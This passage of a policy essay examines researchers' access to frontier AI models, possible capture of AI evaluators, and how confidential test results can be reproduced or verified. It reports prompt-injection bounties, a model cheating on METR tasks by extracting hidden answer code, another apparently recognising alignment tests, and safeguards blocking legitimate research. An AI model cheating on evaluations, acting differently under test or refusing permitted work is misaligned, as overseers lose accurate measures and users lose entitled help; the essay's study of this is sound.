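Developers also run programmes that offer money, cheaper queries or fewer restrictions. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). It pays people who find, for example, hidden text that hijacks an AI agent and makes it leak its user's information. The attack has to work at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private contests for them.

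OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. Participants could attack the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI later ran a similar contest for GPT-5.6 and required accepted applicants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such an agreement may suit professional bug hunters better than academics, whose careers depend on publishing.

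OpenAI also has a network of outside testers, whom it selects by application. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI commissions their work and that some members do as little as five to ten hours a year.

For cybersecurity, outside organisations can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, an essay posted to an AI safety forum in July 2026, named both programs but did not recall an equivalent for research on AI development.

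Some developers have offered researchers subsidised queries, and many let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers. Harrington and Vermeulen found that researchers often could not get the base model (the model before it is trained to be a helpful assistant) or examine its filters separately. They warn that developers can favour research that suits their priorities or does not threaten their business. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances, and that companies often did not notify rejected applicants.

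### The model access gap

The July essay argues that outsiders could soon fall far behind developers' own staff. The author calls this a "model access gap" and focuses mainly on using models for work, such as writing the code for a safety experiment. The essay lists five causes, starting with the one the author expected to matter most.

The first is non-release. In late June 2026 the most capable models were not for sale, and the author saw perhaps a 10 per cent chance that the generation then on general sale would be the last. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so this did not happen. But Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. Better security would not necessarily get a university access. The author points out that Anthropic chose the first recipients of Mythos because they ran critical systems, not because they were the most secure.

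The second cause is the delay between a model's first use inside the company and its release. The essay uses a forecast of how many times faster AI would make software research:

| Date in the forecast | Newest internal model | Model three months older | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | about 2 times | 1.4 |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 9 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 20 |

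The delay is three months in every row, but outsiders' disadvantage grows because the forecast has progress speeding up. If the speed-up instead doubled at regular intervals, a three-month delay would always put outsiders behind by the same factor. The forecast is speculative, and the author thinks it overstates the gap, because outsiders would spend much of their time on subjects where AI helps less than with software.

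Third, the author expected safeguards to matter little and had not seen safety researchers complain about them, but several commenters then did. One said that protections against hacking had been "a huge issue" for their work on controlling AI systems, including with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A researcher at Forethought, which studies the long-term effects of AI, had used Anthropic's Fable for about five days and found that it blocked strategy work fairly often, even though that work was mostly reviewing documents and thinking through arguments. Another commenter said that Apollo did not have access to a version of Fable without the strict limits on AI research.

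These individual reports conflict. One person remembered Fable refusing anything to do with pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, but then looked back and found fewer attempts than they had thought. Something earlier in the conversation may have set off the refusal. Another person had done a lot of similar work on small models without being blocked. The reports show that safeguards stopped some legitimate research in the summer of 2026, but not how much.

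Cost and usage limits are a fourth constraint on outside researchers. One author thought that philanthropists could cover the rising price of the best models if developers added no markup. This would help well-connected safety organisations more than university departments without a donor.

The last cause is that outsiders may be unable to fine-tune a model for their own tasks. The author expected this to matter little, since developers already train their models to do many kinds of work well.

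A commenter objected that using a model and studying it require different things. Groups that use a model as a research assistant want the newest version, few refusals and generous usage limits. An older model may be enough for groups that study it, but they need to fine-tune it, inspect its internals or write the beginning of its answers. The author's reasoning about fine-tuning therefore applies only to using a model. In AISI's sandbagging game, for example, fine-tuning revealed an ability that prompting had not.

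An organisation can have access to a model for testing but not for its own work, or the reverse. METR said OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, but this does not mean its staff could use that version for their own work.

### Models with public weights

Researchers can avoid many of these obstacles by studying an open-weight model, which they can download and run themselves. They can read its activations, fine-tune it and remove its safeguards. Nobody can suspend their account or replace the model halfway through an experiment. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers favoured Meta's Llama models partly for this reason. Licences can still impose conditions. Llama 2's licence ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

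Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones, and AISI found a lag of four to seven months in hacking. Researchers can still use open models to develop methods, such as a probe that detects deception, but the lag is long for anyone trying to warn the public about a new danger, because new closed models can come out within months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

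A finding about an open model may not apply to an equally capable closed one. Companies train their models on different data and to refuse different requests, and products such as ChatGPT add filters and tools. A researcher who wants to know how ChatGPT responds to someone in distress therefore has to test ChatGPT itself.

Some findings from open models are easier than others to apply to closed ones. If a jailbreak works on an open model, a researcher can find out in a few minutes whether it also works on a closed one. But knowing that an open model has no hidden backdoor gives the researcher no information about whether a closed model has one. Testing a jailbreak on a closed model also requires an account and may break the model's terms of use.

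## Who could capture the evaluators?

Researchers who need a developer's permission to study its models have a reason not to upset it. Government evaluators do too, because neither CAISI nor AISI can compel a company to hand over a model. When an industry uses this kind of leverage to bend the work of the public bodies that oversee it, social scientists call it regulatory capture.

### What counts as capture

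The idea of regulatory capture goes back to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. A state can forbid, compel, tax and subsidise, so every industry has something to gain or fear from it. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. An established airline, for example, may welcome a strict licence that keeps new airlines out. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now identify it with the idea. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

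Carpenter and Moss (2013), in their edited book on preventing capture, set a stricter test, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes. Regulation has to shift consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture therefore has to show both effect and intent. One lenient report is not enough, and neither is a bad policy that nobody in the industry wanted. The book's conclusion adds that capture comes in degrees and that people can study how to prevent it.

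The intent requirement leaves out a case that matters for evaluators. Suppose a tester changes "serious" to "notable" in a report because she fears the developer will withhold its next model. If the developer never asked for the change, this is not capture by the strict definition, but the public still gets a softened report. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture more loosely, as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. The tester's edit would count if control over access is a form of influence.

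A developer could gain from a lenient evaluator even though CAISI and AISI are not regulators, because ministers and customers may rely on their findings.

An evaluator's political superiors can also distort its work without any company's involvement. This political control needs different safeguards. Moving an evaluator closer to the president might protect it from companies but expose it more to the president's staff. Elected governments may legitimately set an evaluator's priorities, as the American and British governments both did in 2025. The danger is that they change or suppress its findings for political reasons.

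Pressure could also come from other industries. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would face lobbying from groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and media companies. These groups would probably want harsher findings, which could mislead the public as much as lenient ones.

### How developers could influence a government evaluator

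Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly about American policy. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting (steering which problems policymakers discuss) as an important channel of company influence, and in 13 they named direct advocacy. In nine, they mentioned how companies manage information, such as by withholding facts about their models. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that shut out newcomers. Because the interviews concerned lawmaking, they can help identify which channels to look for but don't show how much companies use them on evaluators.

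A public body that knows less than the companies it oversees has to learn from them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to large technology companies, which have interests of their own. CAISSI and AISI are better placed than most lawmakers because they run their own tests. But the developer still decides which version of a model they get, for how long and with which documents. It can also refuse them the next model, and an evaluator without access to unreleased models loses much of its purpose. Developers have less leverage over the testing of released products, which anyone can buy, and none over the testing of models with public weights.

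Evaluators also need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked at the companies that build them. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel notes that regulators struggle to match private salaries. Companies can fill the gap by temporarily lending staff to a government (secondment), but this raises the same worry about loyalty. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed compared AI with nuclear power in the 1950s. The expert thought moves between government and industry were especially likely in AI, because few credible leaders on AI policy today have no industry ties and would stay out of industry after a government job. Two other experts did not think such moves were a major problem yet.

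An evaluator can favour a former employer out of loyalty or a prospective one out of ambition. The second risk is harder to manage because a government can keep a recruit from Anthropic away from tests of Anthropic's models, but it cannot know which company a tester hopes to join in two years. Barring former laboratory staff altogether would exclude people who know where a developer's own tests are weak.

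Developers are less able to capture the evaluators through money, because public funds pay for both bodies and no developer can cut their budgets. But CAISI gets only $10 million a year, so it may have to rely on developers for expertise it can't afford. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

OpenAI could sincerely want the centre to have more money, because a better-funded centre would depend less on companies and be more likely to catch OpenAI's mistakes. The company might also prefer a voluntary tester it knows well to a new regulator with the power to stop a release. One expert told Wei and colleagues that large companies may support rules that match what they already do, since only their competitors then have to spend more. The request for money fits either motive. The conditions attached to it would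 reveal more, such as whether OpenAI asked Congress to let the centre demand unreleased models, which would put a burden on the company, or wanted a passed test to excuse it from other rules.

Evaluators and developers may also come to share an outlook without anyone applying pressure. In seven of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned the status of industry insiders, whose technical reputation can make officials defer to them. None of the experts suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as some scholars say financial regulators did with banks. A shared outlook is hard to detect because evaluators and developers may agree on the main dangers for good reasons. CAISI's narrow focus is weak evidence of one, since the commerce secretary chose that focus publicly.

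### Who runs the American centre?

CAISI's independence was tested in April 2026, when the government chose Collin Burns as its director and removed him after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that he was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a different account from the Commerce Department, which said it had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the joining process. Both accounts could be true, since the department may have switched to Fall because the White House objected to Burns.

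Removing Burns can be defended as a way to avoid a conflict of interest, because he would have overseen tests of models made by his former employers and their rivals. Giving up his Anthropic shares removed a financial interest, but he could still have had friends at the company or hoped to return there.

It also looks like political control. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, yet SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* and the other reports give only the Anthropic tie as the reason. A conflict-of-interest rule would have treated the two companies alike. The White House had also put two venture capitalists, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, in senior AI posts, so an industry background was not in itself an obstacle. This makes the political explanation more likely, though a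 written rule that the government applied to every candidate would make it less so.

Fall had held senior posts at the Energy Department and worked at the Office of Naval Research. He resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, though a Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but had not done so by November.

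Nothing in these accounts suggests that a company pushed Fall out. But the centre may find it harder to resist pressure from anyone when its acting director also runs its parent institute. In July the White House left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software flaws across the government, although it named the Commerce Department as a participant.

*AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News on 8 November, reported that the White House had requested informal reports from the centre's staff. The story's sources were former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

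The request could have an ordinary reason. Several departments now test models, and the president's staff would want to hear quickly if one found something dangerous. But because the arrangement is informal, outsiders have no written order to examine and cannot tell whether the White House is asking to see results or to change them. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports, and in June the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) questioned two White House officials about this.

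Political control and capture can work together. Some critics of the reporting line fear that officials will play down findings out of deference to the technology industry. A company that cannot sway a tester might persuade the tester's superiors instead. This would meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture if the company did it repeatedly and on purpose. A president can also use an evaluator against a company. Capture should make findings more lenient towards the industry, while political control could make them lenient towards one company and harsh towards another.

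Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has called for a law making the centre a permanent unit of NIST. Such a law would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre but would not by itself stop informal requests.

### Contractors and academics

A contracted evaluator depends on developers more directly than a government body does, because the developer chooses it, decides what it can see and may also pay it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting outside evaluation firms, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit these firms' access or do without their evaluations. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that most organisations behind the leading tests have employment, funding or access ties to the AI systems they evaluate. These ties create an opportunity for influence but do not show that anyone has altered a result.

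*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares an evaluator that depends on developers' fees to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. The paper tests the idea in a simulation with six invented developers, in which the evaluator sells extra attempts at its tests and gives paying developers an early indication of how it will score new tests.

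Dave and colleagues ran two versions of the simulation in which language models made the organisations' decisions. In both, the gap between developers' published scores and their customers' satisfaction widened slightly, by about 0.01 on the simulation's scale. Two runs are too few to establish the size of the effect. The simulation also gave conflicting results on whether a few developers would come to dominate the market. They use it to suggest hypotheses and do not claim to predict what real companies will do.

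The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation, covering access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. These rules can remove the most blatant incentives to favor a developer, but the developer can still choose not to invite an evaluator back.

Academics have more freedom to choose their subjects, but many need something from the companies. Academic capture came up in ten of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held. Universities lack the computers to study very large models, so researchers collaborate with companies that have them and may choose questions useful to those companies. Developers can also fund laboratories, endow professorships or pay for time away from teaching. (The figure of ten counts interviews, so it does not show what share of academics take company money.)

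A company can benefit from funding academics without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 50 academics think a type of model is safe and 50 think it is dangerous. If a developer funds 20 of the first group, and funding doubles what a person can publish, the first group produces 70 papers for every 50 from the second. Each author may be sincere, but someone counting papers would find that 58 per cent call the model safe, even though academics are evenly split.

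*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, adds that technology companies sponsor major conferences on the harms of algorithms, including FAccT and AIES, and that some academics also draw company salaries. Sponsorship evidently does not keep out all criticism, since Birhane and colleagues presented this paper at FAccT and Wei and colleagues presented theirs at AIES. It could still affect which projects people start. A tenured professor risks little by offending a laboratory, but a doctoral student who hopes to work there may choose another subject.

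Journalists need company sources too. Birhane and colleagues cite a count in which technology company representatives supplied 67 per cent of the quotations in the *New York Times*'s coverage, and civil society 6 per cent. Companies generate much of the news about AI, so some imbalance is natural, but the imbalance gives them more chances to frame a story.

### How to tell capture from cooperation

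Testing a closed model requires cooperation, and regular meetings between an evaluator and a developer are therefore poor evidence of capture. Birhane and colleagues identified 27 mechanisms through which companies influence regulation, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They do not claim to measure how much capture occurs. An evaluator's behaviour in particular situations would be more informative:

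| Situation | Consistent with cooperation | A reason to suspect capture |
|---|---|---|
| A developer comments on a draft report | The evaluator corrects facts and removes details that would help attackers | The evaluator softens its conclusion without new data |
| An evaluator hires from a laboratory | The recruit stays out of tests on the former employer's models | The recruit runs those tests and makes them easier to pass |
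| An evaluator uses a developer's own test | It looks for faults and adds tests of its own | It accepts the developer's pass mark without checking it |
| A developer withholds a model | It treats all outside testers alike and explains why | It excludes whichever tester last criticised it |

Some signs of capture would appear only over many reports. Later tests might show that an evaluator was wrong about 16 models, too lenient on 12 and too harsh on four. If its errors were equally likely in either direction, there would be only about a 4 per cent chance of it being too lenient at least 12 times.

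Evidence that an evaluator had underestimated a model would not prove capture, because honest evaluators also tend to underestimate models. AISI concluded that the models it tested on its Zero Energy network were probably more capable than the test had shown. It would be stronger evidence if an evaluator underestimated models much more often when their developers had hired its former staff, because ordinary difficulties with testing would be a less convincing explanation for that difference.

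Even this would show only an effect. Showing intent would take emails, meeting notes or testimony in which a developer sought the change. An article in ProMarket argues that courts are not well suited to deciding whether an industry has captured an agency. It favours a proposal by Senator Sheldon Whitehouse to have inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US government departments, do this instead. An inspector general with the right clearance could compare CAISI's drafts with its final reports without publishing either. This would help less against political control, since the president can dismiss an inspector general too.

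### Do more examiners make capture harder?

Whether more examiners help depends on who chooses them and who controls their access. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of five contractors has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly clearing it. If the developer has to pick one at random and publish the result, the chance of a false clearance is 20 per cent. If the developer can privately try one contractor after another and publish only the first favourable report, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If all five test the model and publish their results, the chance that all five clear it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent.

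The last figure assumes that the contractors are independent, but they could lose that independence if they all need access from the same developer. Say there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer threatens to cut off all five and they all give in. The chance that all five clear the model is then slightly over 10 per cent, and adding contractors who need the same developer's permission barely reduces it. Governments can also create a shared dependence. The White House's request to be the first to test new models nearly removed AISI as a check on American findings.

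Examiners who need nothing from the developer can reduce the risk that remains. If ten academics with their own funding use the public product, and each has a 30 per cent chance of finding the danger, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. The overall risk that nobody reports it then falls from 10 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. But if the danger appears only when the safeguards are off, the academics cannot find it and the risk stays at 10 per cent.

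Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and more technical expertise in government and civil society. Such funding would protect academics who can work with released or open models, but examiners of unreleased models also need access that the developer cannot withdraw in response to a bad report.

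## Why are confidential findings hard to reproduce?

Outsiders can rarely reproduce a test that used deep access to a model, even when the evaluator has nothing to hide. They may lack the model, the questions, the software or the money, and the evaluator's contract may stop it from telling them what they are missing. If they could check the result, they could expose an evaluator that had softened its report to please a developer or a minister.

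### One finding, three checks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test of the restricted model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI had built The Last Ones, a simulated company network on which a full attack takes 32 steps and, by AISI's estimate, would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

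The easiest check is reanalysis, which means recomputing the result from its records. It requires the logs of all ten attempts and AISI's rules for counting a step as complete, but no access to Mythos. It could reveal a miscounted attempt, or one in which the model succeeded because of a fault in the test software.

Rerunning a test requires the same version of the model, the same network, the same harness (the software, tools and instructions through which the model runs) and the same computing limit. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A rerun can show whether the result was a fluke, but it repeats any flaw in the network's design.

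Replication checks the same claim with new tests. For example, a university could build its own poorly defended company network and see whether Mythos can take it over. This requires access to Mythos but not to AISI's network, and it is the best way to learn whether the finding holds elsewhere. But a failed replication is hard to interpret, because AISI may have been wrong or the university's network may just be harder to attack.

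### Which version of the model?

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower. Both versions had the same name, but repeating the original test on the newer one and getting six successes would not show that AISI was wrong about the older one.

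Comparisons between models also depend on which version was tested. Epoch AI describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the older version of Mythos Preview and half as many as the newer one.

A developer may never release an early version of a model, and it may withdraw a version it has released. Charnock and colleagues therefore think it is important that outsiders keep access to a version after the developer replaces it.

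Two testers may test the same version of a model but still have different safeguards on. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one. A customer who repeats METR's tests can't turn the safeguards off. If the customer gets a lower score, refusals could explain the whole difference, so the result doesn't confirm or refute METR's. AISI's report on Mythos gives the number of attempts and the token limit, but not which safeguards were on.

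Some findings also depend on records that customers never see. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But when Apollo read its reasoning, it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52 per cent of these cases, and in none of the comparison cases. An outsider without access to the reasoning could reproduce the correct answers but miss this reason for caution.

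### Secret questions

Evaluators often keep their questions secret so that developers can't train models to answer them. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, shares some of its questions with nobody. It compares a model's score on these with its score on the rest, since a much higher score on the rest could mean the model had seen those questions before. It also reports only overall statistics, so that developers can't work out which questions to prepare for.

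These precautions protect the score but make it harder for anyone else to check. Suppose a model scores 70 on a 100-question test whose answer key is wrong on 20 questions. The true score could be anywhere from 50 to 90, and a reader who sees only the total cannot find the errors.

METR could find errors like these because it had the individual runs. When it reviewed the failures of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven faulty or unfair tasks. Excluding them raised its estimate of the length of task the model could manage from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

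### Two harnesses, two scores

A missing description of the harness can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3, made by ARC Prize, is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a model has to discover for itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also by ARC Prize, gives two scores for Astra, published on the same day: 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

With the Standard harness, Astra had to choose which notes to carry forward as it played. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations so that the model can keep working (a process called compaction). ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how hard the model reasons:

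| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Difference in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
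| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The harness made more difference than the effort setting. Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

ARC Prize labelled both results clearly, but some news reports dropped the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. Astra's score was about 8 times Sol's when both used the same harness, but almost 13 times Sol's in the mismatched comparison. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much retained reasoning and compaction could help Sol.

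A developer's own harness can give a lower score than an outside evaluator's. METR's preliminary estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was under an hour with OpenAI's Codex harness, well below the figure METR got with its own, although the tasks were not exactly the same. If a confidential report leaves out the harness, an outsider can't tell whether a different one would raise or lower the score.

### How METR counted cheating

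The result can also depend on how the evaluator scores each attempt. METR defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

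METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95 per cent interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours, far more than METR's tasks can reliably measure.

The rule for counting cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds without cheating in four, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent (four of seven) if the tester discards those attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is below 16 hours under METR's usual rule and above it under either alternative.

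METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. The choice of how to count cheating had mattered much less for earlier models. Counting it as success raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to only 3 hours 50 minutes, and for GPT-5.4 from about 6 hours to about 13 hours.

If METR had published only its 11.3-hour estimate, outsiders could not have known how much it depended on the scoring rule. Someone with a record of each attempt could apply a different rule without access to Sol. But the record would need to be detailed enough for them to spot the cheating themselves, because the estimate also depends on which attempts METR recognised as cheating.

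### What ten attempts can show

Even a perfect rerun may give a different result, because a model does not do the same thing each time. A Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of success rates that could plausibly lie behind a small number of attempts. If a share p of n attempts succeed, the 95 per cent interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

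The older Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 60 per cent for its success rate. The interval for the newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10, is about 31 to 83 per cent, so the two overlap widely. If the versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 37 per cent of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent.

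The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which gave AISI other evidence that it was stronger. But the ten attempts on The Last Ones are too few to show that it was twice as good.

Ten attempts are also too few to refute AISI's result. Even if an outsider repeated the original test and Mythos failed every time, a gap of three or more successes would arise by chance about 21 per cent of the time between two sets of ten attempts with the same underlying success rate. Only a much larger rerun would be informative when success rates are this uncertain.

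One genuine success shows that Mythos can complete the attack. A reader who trusts AISI's logs can accept this without knowing how often it would succeed.

More attempts also don't make up for having too few tasks. AISI's estimates of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Repeating those six many times would not show how a model would do on a different task.

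Repeating all 12 of ARC Prize's results for Astra once would cost about $359,000. A university could perhaps afford to repeat one, but a single result would not show how much the harness affected the results.

### What the contracts allow

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol begins with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. METR says the two sides informally understood that the review was to check for confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

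OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything based on the work. They also treat a model's outputs as confidential if the version that produced them is still unreleased when the tester wants to publish. Even after a model launches, the outputs of a version without safeguards therefore stay confidential if that version is never released.

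Under the contract terms in one extract, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Information that OpenAI shared in October 2026 could therefore become public in October 2028, but by then newer models would probably have replaced the one it concerned. The contract's terms are also confidential, so a tester may be unable to explain why a detail is missing.

SecureBio's published principles give developers less power. A developer can identify confidential business information for SecureBio to redact, but it can't remove results to hide a model's performance. SecureBio also says whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions. SecureBio has tested OpenAI's models, but it is unclear how these principles fit with OpenAI's right to approve publications. OpenAI describes its extracts as illustrative, so SecureBio may have negotiated other terms.

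Less is public about Apollo and AISI. OpenAI says it reviewed Apollo's report on o1 for confidentiality and accuracy before publication. AISI's two reports on Mythos don't mention whether Anthropic reviewed them.

Evaluators may also keep quiet about what access they have. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, someone from METR wrote that, to their knowledge, METR had publicly discussed its access only for models whose evaluations it had published. According to another comment, METR's reports always state which model version it tested.

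This silence does not prove that a contract forbids disclosure. One commenter suggested that an evaluator might keep special access quiet to avoid becoming a target for hackers, or to keep other organisations from pestering the developer for the same access. Others thought these reasons would not stop an evaluator from complaining about inadequate access.

### What a reader can infer

Readers have more reason to believe a confidential report that a model did something dangerous than a report that it failed to. If the model succeeded, it has the capability whatever harness was used, unless it cheated or the test was faulty. A failure could be due to a poor harness or too small a token budget. OpenAI points out that raising the limit in AISI's network tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and that performance was still rising at the higher limit.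 A reader who doesn't know the harness and the budget can treat a low score only as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

Some conclusions also depend on what the developer told the evaluator. METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk of automating AI research or surviving on its own outside human control. It relied partly on OpenAI's assurances that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these assurances were true and did not verify them.

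METR lists the assurances, so readers can see where its argument could fail. But to support its assumptions about how quickly models might improve, METR says only that OpenAI shared confidential information, so readers cannot judge how strong that evidence is.

### Problems that public research shares

Confidentiality causes only some of these problems. If AISI gave another cleared team its logs, its network and permission to discuss everything, that team would no longer have to guess at the questions or the harness. But its results would still vary between runs, and it could not rerun the test if the developer had deleted the model.

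Random outputs and withdrawn models also make it hard for academics to reproduce tests of public products. Secrecy makes the randomness harder to overcome because fewer people can repeat the test. Withdrawal affects any model that exists only on its developer's servers, whether or not the test was secret.

Public studies can also leave out the settings. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, advises evaluators to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods. An academic who forgot to publish one of these can usually supply it on request, but a contracted evaluator may need the developer's permission to share it.

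Tests for dangerous capabilities pose a further difficulty that ordinary benchmarks don't, because AISI has noted that openness about methods can conflict with the need to keep others from reproducing those capabilities.

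## How can a confidential finding be checked by others?

An evaluator that can't publish its questions or share the model can still let others check parts of its work. It can arrange some of these checks alone, but an outsider needs the developer's help to repeat a test on a closed model.

### Committing to a method in advance

An evaluator can prove that it did not change its method after seeing the results, while keeping the method secret during the test. Before the test, it writes a file containing the tasks, the harness, the scoring rule and the score at which it will call the model dangerous. It adds a long random number and puts the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a different string, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same string. The evaluator publishes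 the string, runs the test and later shows the file to an inspector, who recomputes the string and checks that it matches the published one.

The random number keeps people from discovering the finding by guessing. If the file contained only a score from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

METR disclosed how much its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on the rule for counting cheating, but a less candid evaluator could pick whichever rule gave the more convenient answer. Publishing a hash of the rule in advance would let others detect a later switch, but the evaluator could get around this by publishing hashes of several rules and revealing only one. It therefore has to publish all its hashes where everyone can count them, and eventually reveal the rule behind each. Even then, an inspector can confirm only that the evaluator used its original method,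 which may still be a bad one.

The evaluator can also commit to its results by publishing a separate hash for each run record. An inspector then picks records at random and checks that they match their hashes and that the evaluator scored them correctly. If the evaluator scored 30 of 1,000 runs wrongly, an inspector who reads 100 has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one error. The other 900 records stay secret, but this check would not expose an evaluator that invented records before hashing them.

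### Keeping the model and publishing the harness

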